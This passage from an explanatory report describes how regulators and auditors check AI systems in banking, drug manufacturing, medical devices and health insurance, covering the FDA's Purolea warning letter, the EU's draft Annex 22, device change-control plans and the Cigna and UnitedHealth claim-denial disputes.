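The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that the 2011 text suited language models poorly, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI agents, because safety and soundness require an answer. It also argues that chained agents are harder to govern than single models, because errors spread as each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Many banks respond with a committee and a ban on unapproved tools. The piece calls such a ban an instruction and defines governance as "the auditable evidence that the instruction is being followed".

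The objection is strongest where no statute prescribes the result. If a language model summarises credit files for loan officers and leaves out favourable facts, an auditor has no rule about summaries to apply, and the guidance that would have called for validation does not cover the model, so the bank has to write its own criteria. If it writes them as a procedure for an agent to follow, an auditor could check the agent's logs against it.

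In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and sets no expectations, so it could not fill the gap by itself.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), chose a broader scope. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine learning. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *New Guidance for AI Models*, the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any that process input data to generate results. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline applies whatever the technology. A language model that summarises credit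 files would therefore be covered, although the bank could apply lighter controls if it rated the risk as low.

E-23 is also more specific about records. For every model with more than negligible risk, the institution should record the version, the date it went into production, the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses and the date of the latest review. Monitoring should track external dependencies, including version updates, which would help a bank notice when a provider replaces a model. Reviewers must be independent of the developers. Like SR 26-2, the guideline is based on principles and scales with risk, but an auditor could check its list of required fields far more easily than SR 26-2's call for "sufficient information".

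The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has instead published examples of good and poor practice. *AI in financial services* (2026), released in October, draws them from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples cover treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They explain how existing rules apply, because the FCA has long maintained that it will not write AI-specific rules. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence.

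Examples can help a bank design a control, but they give an auditor a looser standard than a rule would, because a firm can depart from a good example without doing anything wrong. The FCA also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). If a bank's only evidence that a model works is the provider's assurance, the bank has relied on inquiry alone, which is the weakest audit method. In November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. British banks therefore have official expectations for AI agents, which the American guidance leaves out.

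## Drug manufacturing: procedures and records written by AI agents

The US rules for drug factories apply to a factory's documents and the people who approve them, whatever software wrote the first draft. They therefore cover documents written by generative AI, whereas US bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance on models. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the drug factory rules to a small manufacturer that had used AI agents to write its procedures.

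### How a drug factory proves compliance

Drug makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on premises, staff, testing and records. The US rules for finished medicines, called "current" good manufacturing practice (CGMP), are in parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). By law, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker did not follow CGMP, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, so good laboratory results don't prove that the maker complied.

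The rules focus on production because tests of the finished product miss many defects. Many tests destroy the sample, so a laboratory checks only a few units from each batch. If 1% of the bottles in a large batch contain harmful bacteria and the laboratory tests 20 bottles, all 20 will be clean about 82% of the time.

Manufacturers have to show that they controlled each step, mostly with documents. Specifications set the limits that ingredients and products must meet, and written procedures describe how staff should do the work. The master production record is the recipe for a product. For every batch, staff fill in a copy, called the batch record, to show what they weighed, when they did each step and who checked it.

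A clear recipe can still produce bad medicine, so the manufacturer must also validate the process before it sells the product. Typically it makes several full-size batches, takes far more samples than usual and compares the results with limits it set beforehand. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes the validated state as a claim about continuity, meaning that the old test results still count because today's process is close enough to the one the manufacturer tested. Auditors rely on a similar premise when they test an automated control only once.

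Under 21 CFR 211.22, the quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications, and it reviews batch records before the firm releases a product. In a small firm, the unit may be one or two people. Section 211.100 requires written procedures for production and process control. The quality unit must approve them, and staff must follow them and document each step as they perform it.

### The Purolea warning letter

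FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The company made homeopathic drugs, including one labelled "Dermveda Extra Strength Shingles Relief". The FDA reported its findings in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April. A company that ignores a warning letter risks seizure of its products or an injunction, though the letter itself is not a penalty or a court ruling.

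The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. Nobody at the firm reviewed these documents for accuracy or CGMP compliance, and the FDA cited this failure as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c).

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without the process validation that 211.100 requires. The owner replied that she had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told her, but it applies whether or not a manufacturer has been told. The FDA treated her answer as evidence of "overreliance" on AI. It did not publish what she had asked the agent, so readers can learn little from the letter about how good the tool was.

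The AI finding appears under the third of the letter's three numbered CGMP violations, and most of the letter is not about AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable, and it did not adequately test ingredients of a kind that has caused fatal poisonings when contaminated. The quality unit did not review batch records before release. The FDA also classed two products, for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

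An article in Quality Digest calls these the real problems and everything about AI "downstream of them". That is probably right about the danger to patients, but the AI finding is a separate compliance violation. A manufacturer with a clean factory and approved products would still violate 211.22(c) if its quality unit never reviewed its procedures.

According to the trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist, the warning letter to Purolea appears to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a CGMP deficiency. A lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean that the agency opposes AI. The letter supports this, since in it the FDA tells Purolea what to do "if you use AI as an aid in document creation" and does not tell it to stop using AI.

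### Why a better document would not have cured the breach

The FDA objected that nobody had reviewed the AI-written documents, and did not identify a mistake in any particular one. Even if the agent had written flawless procedures, Purolea would still have been in breach, because a person with authority has to approve them. If the quality unit had properly reviewed and approved the same drafts, using AI to write them would have broken no rule that the FDA cited.

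The same goes for process validation. A better agent would have told the owner about it and could have written an excellent plan, but Purolea would still have had to make the batches and test them before selling anything.

An owner who read every page and found it all sensible might still not notice that a requirement was missing. To find omissions, a reviewer has to go through the regulation and look for the procedure that meets each part of it. The owner's answer about validation suggests that nobody at Purolea could do this. Her signature on every page would have recorded her approval, but the requirement would probably still have been missing.

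### What an inspector could have accepted

Suppose an AI agent drafts the master production record for a skin cream, with an instruction to mix the ingredients for 20 minutes at 60°C. An inspector would first look for the name of the person who approved it. That person should belong to the quality unit, be authorized to approve the record under the firm's written procedures, and have the training to judge whether 20 minutes is long enough. They should also be able to point to the reason for the figure, which would normally be in the validation report.

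The approval must be dated before the first batch, and the date must be genuine. In *Cosmobeauti Laboratories Manufacturing Inc* (2023), a warning letter to a sunscreen maker, the FDA reported that members of the quality unit had backdated their review steps on batch records, which it said raised concerns about the validity of the production records. An automatic timestamp from a document system is better evidence than a handwritten date, provided that staff can't change the system's clock or entries.

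An approval covers only the version that the reviewer saw. This needs more care with AI because an agent can rewrite a whole document in seconds. If the quality unit approves a record on Monday and somebody asks the agent to tidy the wording on Tuesday, the new text may give a different processing time, which nobody has approved. The firm needs a version number or digital fingerprint that ties the signature to one exact text. Keeping the agent's draft with the approved version would also help. A dozen corrections with reasons are good evidence that somebody read the draft. If the two versions are identical, the inspector learns less, because the draft may have needed no corrections.

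The evidence so far covers only documents. To establish operating effectiveness, the inspector must find out whether staff followed the procedure on the shop floor. The batch records should include a mixing time for each batch. The inspector can compare those times with the mixer's log, watch an operator at work and ask what happens when a mixer stops early.

As with the lender's AI assistant, a random sample from the whole year can miss problems that follow a version change. Suppose the firm lengthens the mixing time in July, but operators keep using an old printout for the next five batches. An inspector who asked for the first batches after each change would find those five immediately.

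Purolea had told the FDA that it had stopped making drugs. If it resumes, it must notify the agency first and resolve all deficiencies. An authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent used for CGMP work. That wording covers advice as well as documents, so it would apply to a conversation about which tests the law requires. The FDA also says the firm should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and check that the corrections worked.

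Purolea still had obligations after it stopped production because some of its unexpired products were still on the market. The FDA asked how the firm would verify that those products met their specifications. The agency had already rejected the firm's first reply to the inspection because it included neither supporting documents nor adequate evidence of corrective action.

### AI-written replies to British inspectors

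Manufacturers also use AI to answer inspectors. After an inspection in the UK, a company writes to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to explain what caused each deficiency and how it will fix it. MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026), a post on the inspectors' official blog, confirms that some companies have sent AI-written replies that cite nonexistent MHRA guidance. One reply ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the deficiencies. Another, about a serious deficiency that affected patient safety, contained inaccurate information and invented references. The inspectors took over 20 hours to review and answer it instead of about four.

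These companies had left their own checking to the regulator. Producing 90 fluent pages now takes very little effort, but somebody still has to check them against the facts.

Like the FDA, the MHRA accepts AI as a drafting tool. It expects experienced people to review each reply, someone with authority to sign it, and evidence to support its factual claims. Companies may disclose which sections they wrote with AI, but they don't have to. If a reply is inaccurate or far too long, the agency may reject it and may also give the company higher priority for future inspections.

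### What the EU's draft Annex 22 would allow

European regulators have taken a different approach, proposing limits on the type of model manufacturers can use. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, published *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI to their shared GMP guidelines. It covers models that learned from data and that manufacturers use in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models would have to be static, meaning they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs.

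Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications. In other applications, they may use it if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose. Using an agent to write a master production record seems to be a critical application, since a wrong quantity in the record could go straight into the product. A manufacturer could argue that human approval makes the agent's effect on the product indirect, and the draft does not settle the point. If the application is critical, the draft would rule it out, whereas the FDA would allow Purolea to use AI this way after proper review.

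The draft describes in detail how to test the models it does allow. A model has to do at least as well as the process it replaces. For example, if human inspectors catch 92% of cracked glass vials, the acceptance criterion for a camera system that replaces them can't be lower than 92%. An expert in the process has to define the criterion, and the firm must approve it before testing starts. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, so many would have to do that first.

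Now suppose the system catches 190 of 200 cracked vials in the test, or 95%. A system with a true rate of only 92% would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so even 200 cracked vials are barely enough to show that it matches the inspectors. A high overall rate can also hide a weakness. If 20 of the vials had hairline cracks and the system caught 14 of them, it caught 176 of the other 180 but missed 30% of the hairline cracks. Under the draft, test data should therefore include every relevant subgroup in sufficient numbers.

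The firm also has to keep the test data away from the people who train the model, log who has had access, and record how many times the data has been used. The count matters because a developer who keeps adjusting the model and retesting it on the same vials until it passes has fitted the model to those vials.

Once the system is in use, the firm must monitor its performance and check that the inputs still resemble those in the test. If a new supplier's vials have thicker glass, the firm must document the change and either retest the system or justify not doing so. Much of this is evaluation, and an inspector can audit it because the firm must set the criteria in advance and keep the test plan, the test data and the records of changes.

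### How far human review can replace testing

The draft lets a firm test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the firm must then monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records of the reviews. In some cases a person may have to check every output. Drapeau concludes that a final decision to allow generative AI would change little, because a qualified person will have to answer for each decision either way. He proposes approving a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task, after testing whether the reviewer can spot known kinds of error, such as an invented reference.

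In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case that shows the limits of this idea. A drug company used an AI tool to read reports of production incidents and propose a risk level for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company later compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high risk, although some should have been. The tool had learned from the data of a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it did not find them.

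This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible because someone who sees one report at a time cannot notice that a site never gets a high rating. Checking every output more carefully might have caught some of the errors, but the pattern appeared only in the combined records. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

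Several of the draft's other safeguards would be hard to apply to a language model, as Drapeau argues in more detail. A manufacturer that does not know what a provider trained its model on cannot prove that the test cases were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true. The provider may also replace the model without notice, as with the lender's assistant. These objections support caution about critical uses, but they apply less to a drafting tool whose output a competent person can check line by line against a regulation.

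### The status of Annex 22 in late 2026

The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, and many respondents wanted room for generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is drafting the text, has been reconsidering the exclusion. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), the group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, said the drafters were considering focusing on a model's impact and how to reduce its risks, instead of on whether it is deterministic. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists questions about how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated output, and about whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

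Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and PIC/S had not announced its adoption by 12 November. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. Until the Commission publishes a final version, EU inspectors cannot hold a manufacturer to Annex 22 and must apply the existing GMP rules, including the current Annex 11 on computerised systems.

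## Medical devices that change after authorisation

Drug makers try to keep a process the same once they have validated it, but makers of AI-enabled medical devices often want to keep changing their models, because retraining on new data can make them more accurate. The FDA, however, bases its authorisation of a device on tests of one version. An auditor therefore has to check whether the version in use is the one the FDA authorised and, if not, whether the manufacturer was allowed to make the change.

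The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most went through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The manufacturer only needs to document minor changes made later, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. This is a heavy burden for a firm that retrains its model several times a year.

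### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022 Congress also allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes, in the way the plan describes, without a new submission. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), lists three parts that a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

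The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change in enough detail for someone to test it. A firm might plan to retrain its model on more scans from the same kind of patient, or to support additional makes of scanner. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The firm also states whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider plans under which a model adapts to each hospital, so each hospital could end up with a different version.

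The modification protocol sets out how the firm will make and test each change. It covers how the firm will collect data and keep the test cases away from the developers, what will trigger retraining, which results the new version has to achieve, and how users will learn of the update. It should also commit the firm to recording any failed test and not releasing the version that failed. The firm may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The protocol is the most useful part of the plan for an auditor because it contains numerical criteria.

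In the impact assessment, the firm compares the device after each change with the original, describes the benefits and risks, including bias, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. The FDA says that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and that it may respond with seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer writes its own criteria, much as Facebook defined "timely" for its DSA audit, but the FDA reviews those criteria before anyone relies on them.

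Few devices seem to have such a plan so far. An undated item that appears with Medtech Insight's *Review Risks When Making Product Or Process Changes, FDA Official Warns* gives the number as around 107.

### One model, retrained twice

Suppose a device reads CT scans of the head and moves those with possible bleeding to the front of the radiologist's queue. Version 1.0 has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of scans that show bleeding. The device's authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on new scans to raise that figure. Under the protocol, three specialists independently read every test scan, and the majority decides whether it shows bleeding. The manufacturer may release a new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is above 90%. A similar limit applies to false alarms.

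The first retraining produces version 1.1, which flags 470 of 500 test scans with bleeding, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is approximately

0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) = 0.919

The lower end of the confidence interval is above 90%, and false alarms are within their limit, so the manufacturer can release the version without asking the FDA. Had the model flagged 460 scans, or 92%, the lower end would have been 89.6%, and the manufacturer would have had to withhold the new version even though it scored better than the old one.

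The second retraining has the same aim, but the specialists are busy, so the manufacturer uses the hospitals' original reports, each written by one radiologist, to decide which scans show bleeding. Version 1.2 flags 480 of 500, or 96%, which is well above the limit. It is still outside the plan, because the plan specified a different way of establishing the right answer. In a similar example from the FDA, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but uses a different reference standard. The FDA concludes that the maker would need a new submission.

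The rule has a practical purpose. Suppose the panel would have found bleeding in 50 more scans that the hospital radiologists had missed, and version 1.2 flagged only 20 of these. Its sensitivity would be 500 out of 550, or 90.9%, and the lower end of the interval would be 88.5%. The version would have failed if measured as the plan required. But it would still be outside the plan even if the panel had agreed with every hospital report.

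Adding a function is a more obvious departure from the plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains its software for checking the position of feeding tubes to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs to make a new submission because the plan did not mention it.

### The records an inspector would compare

The FDA's authorisation letter gives the title and version number of the plan, so an inspector knows which text applies. The manufacturer's files on the two retrained versions might then look like this:

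| Record | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Released 3 March as a planned retraining | Released 8 September as a planned retraining |
| Test results | 94% sensitivity; limits met; panel of three | 96% sensitivity; limits met; hospital reports |
| Labelling | Updated to 94% on 3 March | Updated to 96% on 8 September |
| Release approval | Signed 1 March | Signed 5 September |
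| Complaint files, first three months | Two complaints, both about slow processing | Nine complaints, six about missed small bleeds |
| Adverse-event reports | None | None, although one complaint describes a delayed operation and lasting harm |

An inspector would find the problem by comparing the test report with the protocol, but would miss it by reading only the version history and the approvals. The complaints suggest that the problem mattered to patients. The manufacturer may also have had to report the delayed operation in the last row to the FDA.

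The inspector should also ask for the results of any failed tests. A retrained model that was no better than version 1.0 would pass the sensitivity test about 4% of the time by luck. If the manufacturer tried ten such models, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be about a third. The inspector cannot rule this out from a file that contains only the successful test.

These records show what the manufacturer released, but a hospital may install an update months late or not at all. US rules help somewhat by requiring most devices to carry a unique device identifier, which changes with a new version, and manufacturers to record it with each complaint. If the complaint files lack the identifier, nobody can tell whether version 1.1 or 1.2 missed the bleeds. An auditor would need the log from the hospital's device to establish which version read a particular patient's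 scan.

### Inspections since February 2026

Every manufacturer also needs a quality system, whether or not it has a change control plan. A revised rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485. It requires manufacturers to control changes to products and software, handle complaints, analyse the data they collect, correct problems and audit themselves.

The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a page of questions and answers, explains that inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the previous rule exempted. In the example, an internal audit from October might show that the manufacturer already knew about the missing panel. But firms may write these documents less frankly if they expect the regulator to read them.

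An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. But the FDA accepts reports from a voluntary international scheme, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in place of its own routine inspections. In that scheme, recognised outside organisations audit a manufacturer once for several countries' regulators.

The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual for its inspectors, instructs them to check that manufacturers assess whether a change affects the device's authorisation. Inspectors' formal observations may cover only whether the manufacturer's procedures are adequate and whether it followed them, not "the adequacy, safety, or efficacy of a particular design". An inspector could object that the manufacturer skipped the panel for version 1.2, but not that a sensitivity of 91% is too low for a device of this kind. The FDA's reviewers judge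 performance when they authorise the device. If the inspector thinks version 1.2 needed a new authorisation, the FDA's device centre must agree before the inspector can list this as an observation.

Inspectors choose records based on the product's risks and their own experience, not at random, so a clean inspection does not establish an upper limit on the share of complaints or updates that the manufacturer mishandled.

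### Monitoring performance in use

Some monitoring is mandatory. Manufacturers must collect and investigate complaints. They must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to cause one if the malfunction happened again. They must also report corrections and removals they carry out to reduce a risk to health.

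These duties depend on somebody noticing a problem. If the CT software misses a bleed and the radiologist finds it an hour later in the ordinary queue, the radiologist may not consider this a malfunction, because the software is known to miss some bleeds. A fall in sensitivity from 94% to 85% would consist entirely of such cases, and nobody could detect it from any single one.

To detect the fall, somebody has to compare the device's outputs with confirmed diagnoses over time. The guidance on change control plans recommends this kind of monitoring. It includes questions for manufacturers about how they will find changes in particular groups of patients, how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events, and when they would return to an earlier version. A manufacturer can instead explain why it considers such monitoring unnecessary. If the FDA authorises a plan that includes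 monitoring, the manufacturer has to carry out that monitoring.

If a device has no plan, the general rules do not require its accuracy in use to be measured at regular intervals, although the FDA can attach conditions to an individual authorisation. The quality-system rule applies to manufacturers, so it does not require hospitals to measure accuracy either.

The FDA acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. The agency asked which measures manufacturers and hospitals already use, where they get the data, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated that the document was not draft guidance and did not propose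 a change of policy.

The quality-system rule and the new inspection manual took effect two months later but did not result from the request, since the FDA had published the rule in February 2024. They apply to all kinds of devices and do not specify how far a model's accuracy may fall before the manufacturer must act. Until the FDA does, an auditor can hold a manufacturer only to limits in its authorisation, change control plan or own procedures.

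### The sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

An older study shows how much testing a model already in use can reveal. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with the patients' records, which showed sepsis in 2,552 stays.

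The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. The researchers found 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

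These are poor results for a widely used product, but they did not by themselves show that anyone had broken a rule. The FDA had not authorised the model, so there was no authorised version or acceptance limit to compare it with. No regulation set a minimum accuracy for such tools. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which accounts for some of the gap between their figures. The study would have been evidence of a breach if, for example, a contract had promised an area under the curve of at least 0.75 on the researchers' definition.

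In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an earlier version. Local training may well make the model more accurate, but a test at one hospital then provides less evidence about the version used at another.

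### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are the most visible sign that a device on the market has a problem. A medical device recall is often a correction, such as a software fix, and the hospital keeps the device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty.

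A later study supports the last finding only weakly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and counted 43 that had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices and for the problems reported with them, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices whose documents did not say whether there had been a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

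Hardware had the strongest association with recall. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall hazard 4.45 times that of standalone software, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI.

The researchers also searched the FDA's adverse-event database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device, and found no report in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Searching by name probably missed some reports, but if the figure is even roughly right, an auditor cannot treat an empty adverse-event file as good evidence that a device works.

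Neither study can show how often an update causes harm. Lee and colleagues sorted the 182 recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave, and only two were classed as changes after release. That number is probably too low, because a manufacturer might record a faulty update as a diagnostic error. The study also excluded software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls. If a manufacturer releases a bad version and quietly replaces it a month later, the only record may be in the manufacturer's own version history.

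## Health insurance claims: proving that a person reviewed the decision

US health insurers often have to show that a person thought about a decision before signing it, which is harder than using a device maker's version history to show which software read a scan. Many states require an insurer's own doctor, usually called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and apply the insurer's coverage policy.

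The usual evidence that a person reviewed a decision is the doctor's name on it. Like the quality unit's approval in a drug factory, the signature shows that somebody approved the decision, but not what they looked at. If the doctor's screen shows only the software's recommendation and a button, even a conscientious doctor cannot review the case, so the control is badly designed. If the records are available but the workload leaves no time to open them, the design may be sound but the control does not operate. An auditor who sees only the signature cannot tell either case from a 20-minute review.

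### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. Software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with the list. Cigna pays if they match, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director to be denied. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

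According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had less than ten seconds for each. This calculation uses only the number of denials, so it holds even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

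Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended PxDx as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and said that reviewing each one would mean hiring many more doctors. His defense doesn't show that Cigna met the review requirement. If the list is medically sound, a doctor's review might change few decisions, but that is an argument for relaxing the requirement.

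The case that opened ProPublica's investigation also shows that a real review can reach the wrong decision. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor, who had apparently consulted the patient's records, upheld the denial because they showed no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would ordinarily have required a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

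In July 2023, Cigna published its own account of PxDx in response to what it called "recent media misrepresentations" (Cigna, 2023). It describes PxDx as simple code matching that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. It says the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also maintains that its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match.

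Only this last statement is relevant to the charge, because the dispute is about the 6% of claims that Cigna did not pay automatically. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. An auditor could probably settle this from the logs, if they record what the doctors opened.

Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, which automatically refuses bills with unsuitable codes. But ProPublica says Medicare's automatic check rejects claims for wrong coding, not on medical grounds. Cigna's letter to the vitamin D patient said the test was not "medically necessary". An auditor would therefore start with the denial letters, because the reason Cigna gave determines whether a doctor had to be involved.

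Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that Cigna's PxDx system had denied their treatment. Patients can't easily tell from a denial letter which process produced the decision, and the insurer holds the records that would show this.

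The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court in late October to let them represent all affected patients, and that written arguments on the request continue until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

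### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for patients who move from a hospital to a skilled nursing facility. The tool compares each patient with a database of past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

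The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override patients' doctors, knowing that the tool had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Potter also writes that naviHealth's internal 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

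UnitedHealth denies the allegations. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. Only the medical directors, about 122 licensed physicians, may deny care, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review.

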